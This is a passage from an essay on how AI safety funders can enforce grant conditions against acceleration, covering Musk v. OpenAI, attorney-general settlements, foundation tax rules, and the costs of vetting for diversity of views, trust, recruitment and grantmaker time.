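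Other courts have made exceptions. In 1971, R. Brinkley Smithers announced a gift of $10 million to a New York hospital for an alcoholism treatment centre. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, his letter required his approval for detailed plans and staff appointments. After his death, the hospital decided to sell the centre's building. The attorney general settled with the hospital, but Smithers's widow rejected the terms and sued on behalf of his estate. In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hosp. Ctr* (2001), the Appellate Division of the New York Supreme Court let the estate sue alongside the attorney general.

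In the California case, a foundation gave UCLA $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The professor had to be a trained cardiac surgeon with a strong research record. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's San Francisco campus for the same purpose. The foundation claimed that UCLA had appointed an unqualified person over objections from the foundation and the attorney general. The trial court dismissed the case for lack of standing, but the appeal court reversed that. It held that the foundation could sue under its contract, and could have sued even if the gift had created a trust. The ruling came before any trial, when the judges had to accept the foundation's reading of an ambiguous document, so it doesn't guarantee that other donors will succeed.

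An AI safety funder could likewise name a second recipient. For example, if a research institute gave a frontier AI company exclusive use of a benchmark, the institute's unspent grant money would go to another safety nonprofit. This makes the forfeiture explicit and gives the second nonprofit a reason to monitor the institute.

In England and Wales, the Charity Commission and the Attorney General supervise charities. Anyone else who wants to sue over how a charity is run generally needs permission from the Commission or a court, and a stronger interest in the charity than an ordinary member of the public has. Donors don't automatically qualify. A funder can avoid this problem with a contract, but English law requires each side of a contract to give something in return, and a court might not count a grantee's promise to spend a gift as asked. Careful funders therefore sign the agreement as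 a deed, a formal document that binds the grantee without any exchange. A deed also extends the usual time limit for suing from six years to twelve.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI nearly resolved whether a donor can hold an AI developer to its original mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He left the board in 2018 but continued paying for office space until September 2020. In August 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by effectively becoming a for-profit company that kept its technology closed.

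Musk had no signed agreement. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that his only written evidence was emails and social media posts. In a 2015 exchange, Sam Altman described a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless its leaders firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about that structure. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring.

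Some lawyers were more sceptical. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor of business law, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

Musk did better on standing, because Gonzalez Rogers accepted that someone who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it. OpenAI objected that Musk had given part of the money through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations for another project. He had given more through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants but no longer own the money. The judge let the case go to trial anyway. Many AI safety donors also give through intermediaries, so the ruling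 should encourage them. But it is one federal judge's interpretation of California law, which the state's courts don't have to follow.

After a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the suit (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026). IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates in November 2021 and August 2022 for two other counts. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

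The jurors didn't publish their reasons, but there was plenty of evidence that Musk knew. Altman had sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Musk replied that he learned the full extent of the change only in 2022. He had some support for this, since Gonzalez Rogers had noted before the trial that nothing suggested Altman had told Musk the details of the investors' profit cap or that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit.

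No one decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise, because the jury found Musk's claim late and jurors were instructed on the verdict form to skip that question if they did. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers promised to appeal. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact.

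Musk couldn't appeal immediately because his antitrust claims were still before the same court, so he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August 2026, reports that the court had not entered one, that Musk had filed no notice of appeal, and that the two sides were in mediation. No appeal in this case seems to have been reported by December 2026. The appeal by Musk's company xAI that made news in the summer concerns a separate trade secrets dispute.

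### Writing it down and acting in time

Funders can draw a fairly narrow lesson from this case, which is to put the condition in a signed and dated document, specify what would breach it, and act soon after they learn of a breach. California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract and two over an oral one. If the two sides want more time to talk, they can sign an agreement that pauses the time limit.

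A funder should also be careful about paying after a breach, because the grantee could present the payments as consent. Musk kept paying for OpenAI's offices for about 18 months after it announced its for-profit arm. A short letter with each payment, saying that the funder still objects, would weaken a claim of consent.

A written condition may also influence later investors. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI assured it that the deal would not breach an obligation to anyone else. A year earlier, Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, but there was no signed agreement between Musk and OpenAI for Microsoft to examine. If there had been one, OpenAI would have had to disclose it, renegotiate it or give Microsoft a false assurance.

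### What the attorneys general obtained

State officials achieved more than Musk did, without a trial. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have challenged its restructuring in court. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

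The two offices agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the revised plan. In return, OpenAI accepted the Foundation's present powers over the company's directors and the release of its models. It also agreed to several other terms:

- Within a year, the nonprofit's board would have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI would give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.
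- The company would keep working to reduce the risks its products pose to teenagers.
- OpenAI would stay in California.

The attorneys general had so much influence because OpenAI needed their answer quickly. SoftBank, a major investor, could have reduced its planned investment if OpenAI had not finished the restructuring by the end of 2025. A private funder rarely has a comparable opportunity unless its agreement requires the grantee to ask for its consent.

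Donors have no obvious way to enforce these terms if an attorney general does not act. Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for permission to sue on the state's behalf, and had received no answer by March 2025. Bonta also declined to join Musk's suit. He may have had good reasons, since Musk ran a competing company and offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets during the case. But a donor with no competing company would also have depended on Bonta.

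### What private foundations must already do

US tax law already requires private foundations to monitor some of their grants. A private foundation is a charity that typically gets its money from one family or company. If it funds a body that isn't a public charity, such as a start-up, it generally has to exercise what the law calls "expenditure responsibility". This involves the following steps:

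1. Before the grant, the foundation looks into the recipient's management and record.
2. The recipient signs an agreement that states the purpose of the grant. It promises to repay anything it spends on other purposes, to keep proper records and to let the foundation inspect them. It also promises not to spend the money on lobbying or election campaigns.
3. The recipient reports at least once a year on its spending and progress, and the foundation reports on the grant to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).
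4. If the recipient misuses money, the foundation takes all reasonable steps to recover it. It also holds back further payments until it has assurances that this won't happen again.

Suppose a foundation gives a start-up $500,000 for a tool that monitors AI agents, and the start-up spends $120,000 of it on marketing another product. If the foundation stops paying but makes no effort to recover the money, it can owe a tax of 20% of the misused sum, or $24,000. If it still doesn't correct the problem, it can owe a further tax of 100%, or $120,000. Managers who knowingly approved an improper payment can owe tax personally. The foundation doesn't have to sue a recipient that clearly couldn't pay.

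These duties give the foundation a strong reason to enforce the grant agreement, since the IRS can penalise it for neglecting them. They also make it easier to ask a start-up for reports and access to its accounts, because the foundation can explain that the law requires them. But the rules are designed to keep the money in charitable use, not to prevent the acceleration of AI. Most established AI safety nonprofits in the United States are public charities, so grants to them normally fall outside these rules. A foundation can still use the same terms in those grants voluntarily and add a limit on capabilities work.

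### Remedies outside court

For most grants, a lawsuit costs more than it is worth. Suppose a funder has a 60% chance of recovering $200,000 and would spend $150,000 on lawyers. In the United States, each side usually pays its own legal costs even if it wins, so the funder would lose $30,000 on average. The grantee can do the same calculation, so it may not take a threat to sue seriously. Enforcement is also slow. Musk's lawsuit took 21 months to reach a verdict. The US government can cut off a grantee without suing, but it still took about six years to suspend EcoHealth Alliance.

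The funder can instead withhold the next payment. This works immediately and costs almost nothing, but the grantee may have a claim against the funder if the agreement doesn't allow it. Refusing to renew a grant is easier still, because the funder owes nothing after the current grant ends and needn't prove a breach. It can decide that the organisation has moved too far from the work the funder wanted to support. This gives a funder some protection even when the condition was vague or existed only in conversation.

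Telling other funders can have a much larger effect. A few organisations provide most of the money for AI safety, so a small nonprofit might lose several grants if one of them criticises it. The funder should stick to facts it can prove, partly to avoid a defamation claim. If it warns others only that someone "went over to capabilities", that person might be a researcher who took a job testing models for dangerous behaviour. It would also be fair to show the grantee the complaint first and pass on its reply.

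Public criticism reaches people whom the funder doesn't know, including possible recruits and customers, but some of them may approve of the conduct being criticized. The outcry over Mechanize, for example, didn't stop the company from raising money or making its deal with Google. An investor who wants to automate the economy has no reason to mind that safety funders disapprove. Losing access to safety grants also matters little to founders in this position, because they no longer need the money.

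Musk's threat in September 2017 to stop funding OpenAI shows how quickly this kind of influence can disappear. He was one of its largest donors, and its leaders hurried to reassure him. After Microsoft invested in 2019, his remaining payments can hardly have mattered. Even in 2017, the reassurance was less reliable than it sounded. That November, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a type of for-profit company. Musk accepted emails when he could have asked for a signed agreement while OpenAI still needed his money.

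## What do vetting and conditions cost in diversity of views, trust and recruits?

Vetting and conditions have drawbacks for a funder even if no grantee ever breaks a condition. Sceptics may stop applying, grantees may keep criticism to themselves, and researchers with good job offers may decide that the grant isn't worth the terms. These effects are hard to measure because they are mostly things people don't do.

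### Hiring for shared views

After former Epoch AI staff founded Mechanize, one commentator argued that forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. Because a job gives people knowledge and opportunities, the commentator thought employers should also consider how recruits might use these after leaving.

Another participant replied that if an organisation hires only people who expect powerful AI soon and think it dangerous, its forecasts will restate what it already believed. The participant found it refreshing that one of Mechanize's founders had said human-level AI was 30 to 40 years away, in a community where many people expect it much sooner.

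In an invented example, ten forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, so their median is 7.5%. If the organisation hires only people whose estimate is at least 5%, the median rises to 20% without any new evidence. If it turns away only one of the two people at 1%, because that person plans to start an AI company, the median rises to 10%. Debate among colleagues may not correct such a bias, given how little two months of discussion changed minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

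The same participant said that an organisation can't both hire people with varied views and make sure that none of them leaves to speed up AI. Someone who thinks automating work will help the world sees nothing wrong with founding a company to do it.

Others thought this left out too many people. Someone can expect AI to take decades and still consider it dangerous. One contributor thought the risk of extinction was low, though at least 1 in 1,000, and that even this risk made acceleration wrong. An organisation could hire all these people and still have plenty of disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive and how it will affect the economy.

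The first commentator then posted a compromise written by ChatGPT and endorsed all of it. It proposed that a forecasting organisation welcome any view about AI but agree with its staff on what conduct would betray its purpose, much as journalists with different politics agree not to take bribes. The critic objected that a weak norm wouldn't have stopped Mechanize, while a strong one would put off the independent-minded people the organisation needs. The critic also thought a contract forbidding staff to found AI companies would be onerous and probably illegal.

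The critic is right that any effective rule will put some sceptics off, but how many depends on the rule. A sceptic who has no plans to start a company loses little by promising to give a month's notice before doing so, but would have much more reason to avoid an employer that asked recruits to agree with it about the risks of AI.

A forecasting organisation's staff can also be biased without any screening. Another participant in the debate worried that people who are optimistic about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on their staying optimistic. A forecaster who might want to raise money from AI investors next year has a reason to find those investors' arguments convincing. Dropping all grant conditions would not remove this incentive.

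### Does dependence on one funder discourage criticism?

Screening applicants for their views does more damage when one funder dominates a field. If a field has ten funders of similar size, an applicant rejected by one can try the other nine. Coefficient Giving committed about ten times as much to AI safety in 2025 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended, so its preferences affect what the whole field studies.

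In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the main approach to studying threats to humanity's survival and called for more varied definitions and methods. They also wrote that much of the field's money came from a few billionaires. By their count, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had by then granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

When they released the paper, its two authors said that senior scholars had privately warned them against publishing it, fearing that criticism of central figures in effective altruism would cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The two said they didn't know whether this fear was justified, but that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

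That admission weakens the case against the funders, but fear could still have been discouraging criticism. If senior researchers believe that a funder punishes critics, they will advise their juniors to keep quiet, even if the funder has never punished anyone. The funder may not learn about the problem, because the people who are afraid won't report it.

William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry to hear this and would be excited to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. Cremer later said his team had shown no interest in following up her proposals for reform.

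A group of anonymous critics later made a similar complaint about effective altruism. When readers asked for examples of work that fear had suppressed, the critics answered that there were few because people don't publish what they are afraid to publish. This is a fair point, but it means that a lack of examples can't count against their claim. Somewhat better evidence came from the comments on their post, where several people said they had kept quiet about particular issues for fear of losing access to funding or the community.

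Open Philanthropy could counter with a list of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised frontier AI companies, posted by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI policy grantmaking. He corrected the list after a reader noticed that it included journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded. The corrected list suggests that grantees feel free to criticise AI companies, but it is weak evidence about whether they feel free to criticise their funder. One critic guessed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticised it, but that public criticism of Moskovitz or his foundation could well affect a grant.

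No published survey seems to have asked how many AI safety grantees have withheld a criticism or an unpopular opinion because they feared losing funding. An outside researcher could find out with an anonymous questionnaire, ideally one also sent to people who decided not to apply. For now, the evidence consists of personal accounts, mostly from people unhappy enough to write them.

Vetting applicants for their views is also less accurate when they are afraid to speak openly, because the funder rejects only the sceptics who admit their doubts.

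### Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes

Grantees can also lose trust in a funder when they don't know what it objects to. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes within its focus areas. Those causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It had told the grantees immediately affected, but it did not name the causes in the announcement.

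Readers of *An update from Good Ventures*, a post that shared the news with the effective altruism community, compiled a partial list from what they had heard. It included wild animal, insect and shrimp welfare, and research on whether AI systems could have moral status. Some readers assumed Good Ventures had stopped believing in this work, while others suspected it feared bad publicity.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy. Its head, Oliver Habryka, thought Good Ventures was avoiding particular methods, associations and conclusions, even in work on problems it cared about. He expected this to discourage people from following an argument wherever it led.

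Moskovitz replied that publicity was only part of the reason, because each unusual cause also took time, energy and political influence, which he had less of than money. He felt responsible for everything his money supported, and critics held him responsible too. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for the man, but local critics blamed him anyway, and a public clarification helped only a little.

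A funder whose grantee goes on to found a capabilities company is in much the same position. People will say the funder paid for the company, as they said of Open Philanthropy and Mechanize, and the funder may reasonably want to avoid that criticism.

Moskovitz also said he preferred not to discuss specific decisions because each explanation gave critics something new to attack. Withholding explanations spares the funder some arguments, but grantees then have to guess which work might lose them their next grant, and cautious ones will avoid more than the funder wants. Based on Habryka's account of how people at Open Philanthropy felt, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, and said he hadn't intended it.

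According to an account in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, much of the recent work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities had depended on grants in the areas that Good Ventures left. Another funder promised to sustain its work on insects through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The account also suggests, more speculatively, that the organisation lost significant money for research on AI sentience.

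None of this concerned acceleration, but a funder that dislikes acceleration and never defines it could have the same effect. A research institute might cancel a useful benchmark or decide against hiring a sceptic because it guesses that the funder would object. It might also stop telling the funder about its contacts with AI companies, which would deprive the funder of the early warning it most needs.

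### Studies of grants with few conditions

Most of the evidence on what grantees do with more freedom comes from outside AI. The largest study concerns MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations without restricting how or when they spend it. Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues surveyed recipients for *Breaking the Mold* (2025), a report by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research nonprofit. Leaders of 813 organisations replied, 43% of those invited. The median gift was $5 million, 77% of the recipient's budget in the previous year.

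Seventy per cent of the leaders said the gift had significantly strengthened, or would strengthen, their ability to achieve their mission, and nearly 90% reported no negative consequences. Twenty organisations, about 2%, reported a major challenge. Tax filings support some of what the leaders said. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's expenses had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% at similar nonprofits, and recipients held about twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

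However, people who have received $5 million in unrestricted money are likely to speak well of the arrangement. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had also received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study. A bigger problem is that the comparison organisations got nothing from Scott, rather than restricted gifts of the same size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having no restrictions from the effect of the money. The survey also didn't ask whether any recipient had moved into work that Scott would oppose.

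Scott's team had also chosen the recipients through private research into their finances, results and leadership. The study therefore supports careful vetting followed by few conditions, but it provides much less evidence about what would happen if a funder dropped both.

Evidence about individual scientists comes from Fast Grants, a programme that raised over $50 million for COVID-19 research in 2020 and made more than 260 grants, the first within 48 hours. Recipients could move the money to any other COVID-19 research and had to send only a one-paragraph update each month. Its founders reported in Future (2021), an online technology magazine, on a survey that asked recipients what they would do if they could spend all their existing funding, from any source, as they liked.

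| Answer | Share of recipients |
|---|---|
| Would change their research programme "a lot" | 78% |
| Would become more ambitious | 81% |
| Would work outside their usual field | 62% |
| Would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely | 44% |

Only 81 recipients answered, and they described what they would do, which often differs from what people actually do. They were also an unusual group, because the programme had selected active researchers willing to work fast in an emergency. But even if the true figures are half as large, ordinary grant terms keep many good scientists from the research they think most valuable.

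For a funder worried about acceleration, the third row shows both a cost of restricting researchers and a risk of leaving them free. A safety researcher who can change fields may find a neglected problem that no reviewer would have thought of, or may become interested in training more capable models. A grant that excludes two or three activities and leaves the rest open keeps most of the benefit of that freedom.

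A later experiment suggests that the terms of a single grant matter less than the Fast Grants survey implies. Economists offered academic researchers a hypothetical grant, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would change their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without tenure. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Overall, the effects were small. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studied the findings, suggested that one grant can't do much to change the incentives scientists face throughout their careers.

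These results are compatible because the founders of Fast Grants asked about all of a scientist's funding, while the economists asked about one grant. A professor with five grants can put up with one restrictive funder, but an independent AI safety researcher often lives on a single grant, so a restriction in it applies to nearly all their work.

### Can written conditions build trust?

Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's *A fast response to COVID* describes what the British foundation learned from 396 survey responses about its emergency grants. The foundation concluded that its trust and flexibility had been worth more to grantees than the money alone. The respondents were its own grantees and had good reason to be polite, but it is plausible that they wanted to be trusted.

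Conditions can signal distrust. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player chose how much money to give up, and a second player received double that amount. The second player could first impose a minimum. Imposing a low minimum reduced the average amount given, because many first players took it as a sign of distrust. Later replications often found a smaller effect. The result is a reason to leave out petty requirements, such as permission for small budget changes, that show suspicion and protect very little.

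But grantees are still held to a funder's expectations when the funder has written no conditions. Barnett knew of no grant term about slowing AI down, but critics still accused Mechanize's founders of betrayal. A sentence in the grant agreement about starting AI companies might have prevented that dispute in 2025, though it might have led to a less serious but awkward conversation in 2022. Any of the three founders who objected to it could then have refused the money or the job.

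Readers made a similar argument during a dispute over AI policy grants. Muehlhauser had confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though he said the limits were fuzzy and might change. One reader had no objection to the preference but wanted a funder of that size to state such preferences openly, so that people who cared about the work could look for other donors or take well-paid jobs and fund it themselves.

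A written condition builds trust only if people can tell what it means. The Future of Life Institute published its donation clause where every applicant could read it, which is much fairer than an unspoken expectation, but didn't make clear how long fellows would have to pay. A funder can easily check whether future grantees will agree on what a condition means by asking a few current grantees whether three or four example cases would break it.

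The funder also has to keep to the conditions it wrote. If an agreement forbids only selling training data to frontier AI companies, and the funder then refuses to renew a grant because a researcher praised fast AI progress on a podcast, other grantees will conclude that the real rules are still unwritten. The funder is entitled to refuse, but it should expect people to be more guarded with it afterwards.

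### Stipends and company pay

AI safety funders often compete with frontier AI companies for researchers, and the companies pay far more. The table shows advertised pay from 2025 and 2026.

| Position | Pay before tax |
|---|---|
| Buterin doctoral fellow in the US, UK or Canada | $40,000 a year, plus tuition and fees |
| Buterin postdoctoral fellow | $80,000 a year |
| Fellow in Anthropic's safety research programme | $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year |
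| Safety researcher employed by Anthropic | More than $300,000 a year, plus shares |

Someone who could get the last of these jobs but becomes a doctoral fellow instead gives up at least $260,000 a year, or $1.3 million over five years, not counting shares. Few people have that choice when they start a doctorate, but many do by the end.

Shares can be worth more than the salary. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, though a few very large packages probably raise that average a lot. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that such offers were for a small number of senior people. No charity can match these offers, and the terms of a fellowship hardly matter to the few people who receive them.

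Conditions matter more to people who would accept lower pay to work on safety but want to keep their options open. A funder can compensate them with higher stipends. Paying the 15 Buterin doctoral fellows $100,000 a year instead of $40,000 would cost another $900,000 a year, about an eighth of what the Future of Life Institute gave in institutional grants in 2025. Some universities limit what a doctoral student may receive, so the funder might have to pay part of the money after graduation.

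### Who refuses a condition first?

Researchers with the best alternatives have the least reason to accept a restrictive grant, so a condition could drive away the strongest ones and leave the funder with weaker fellows. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer's terms attract the people the offerer least wants.

Suppose a clause requires fellows to donate half of a $400,000 salary for one year if they join a frontier AI company. An outstanding applicant who thinks they have a 50% chance of joining one expects the clause to cost them $100,000. A weaker applicant, with a 5% chance of being hired, expects it to cost $10,000. If the fellowship is worth $50,000 more to each than their next-best option, only the weaker applicant accepts.

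A third applicant, as good as the first but certain never to join such a company, loses nothing by accepting. The clause therefore deters able people who might join a company and keeps those who won't, which is much of what the Future of Life Institute wants from it. The real loss is undecided applicants who refuse because of the clause but would have stayed in independent safety research anyway. If 20 strong applicants refuse and 12 of them would have stayed, the funder loses those 12 to keep its money from the other eight.

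There seems to be no direct evidence on whether any grant condition has changed who applies for AI safety grants. The Future of Life Institute has not published how many people applied before and after it introduced the donation clause, or how many turned down an offer. The economists who tested hypothetical grants didn't examine whether different terms would attract different applicants, though Bergstrom thought they might.

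A large unrestricted gift makes a nonprofit less dependent on other funders, so if restrictions were very unpopular, many of Scott's recipients should have begun to refuse restricted grants. According to Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, 36% now asked for more unrestricted grants, but only 4% had turned down a grant because it was restricted. About 10% had refused a grant that didn't fit their values and strategy, though the two groups may overlap. These figures hint that most organisations would prefer fewer conditions but still take the money. Individuals who have an offer from a company might be more likely to refuse.

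Light terms can attract good applicants when money is scarce. The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 serious ones within a week. According to Future, a large share of the grants went to scientists at the top 20 institutions, many of whom had little or no other funding for the work. A form that took under half an hour surely drew applicants, but so did the pandemic and the slowness of the government's own programmes, so nobody can say how much of the demand came from the terms.

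A funder could get better evidence by selecting its fellows first and then attaching the condition to a random half of the offers. If 90% accepted without the condition and 70% accepted with it, the funder would need about 62 offers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Buterin programme is far too small for this, but a large training programme could run such a test in a year or two, or several small funders could run one together.

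At the other extreme from the donation clause, Open Philanthropy's 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research* encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" its topics. It noted that many researchers had recently switched to safety work and done it well. The grants ranged from quick payments for access to AI models to initial funding for new organisations.

Such an invitation brings in skilled people whom a demanding funder would never meet. It also brings in people whose opinions about AI risk are new and therefore a weaker guide to what they will do later. Some newcomers will try safety research for a year, then take the skills they gained to a company. The funder has to decide whether the newcomers who stay justify supporting the ones who leave, and it can only do that if it tracks where they all go.

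### The cost in grantmakers' time

Coefficient Giving says it has more money than its staff can give away well. It routinely hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. It also stopped running an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding founders for new organisations. It says that when it lacks a grantmaker, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

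Time spent on vetting therefore delays a lot of grant money. Suppose a grantmaker works 1,800 hours a year and moves $30 million, which Coefficient treats as a low estimate for a new employee. That is almost $17,000 in grants per hour. The table shows how much grant money different checks would delay if the grantmaker handled 60 grants a year.

| Check for acceleration risk | Hours a year | Grants delayed |
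|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on every grant | 30 | $0.5 million |
| Five hours on the ten riskiest grants, half an hour on the rest | 75 | $1.25 million |
| Five hours on every grant | 300 | $5 million |

Coefficient calls it plausible for someone to move $100 million a year, and for that person the last figure would be nearly $17 million. A year's delay matters most to funders who expect transformative AI soon, and they are often the ones who worry most about acceleration. The middle option seems sensible for them, as long as they can recognise the ten riskiest grants without investigating all 60.

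A grant review can take only minutes. Fast Grants had 20 reviewers, who each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours reviewing. Together they handled more than 6,000 applications, so each application got at most about four to eight minutes of reviewer time in total. The founders doubted that more reviewing would have changed many decisions. But the reviewers were judging whether active scientists had a good idea about COVID-19, and a few minutes are unlikely to show what an applicant will do in three years.

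A commentator who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that the shortage has to be so severe, because the fund hires people for a month or two to look into a set of organisations and moves millions of dollars on their advice. Muehlhauser replied that this works for unsolicited applications, but his team increasingly has to work out what the field is missing and persuade someone to build it, which takes longer and requires more background knowledge.

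His answer suggests a way for vetting to take less of grantmakers' time. A funder could hire temporary staff to call referees, read applicants' public writing and ask a fixed set of questions, since these tasks don't require knowing the whole strategy. Funders could also share what they find, as one reader proposed, so that each applicant is vetted only once. This would save a lot of time, but a mistaken reference would then reach every major funder in the field. Funders that share notes should at least let applicants see and answer anything that counts against them.
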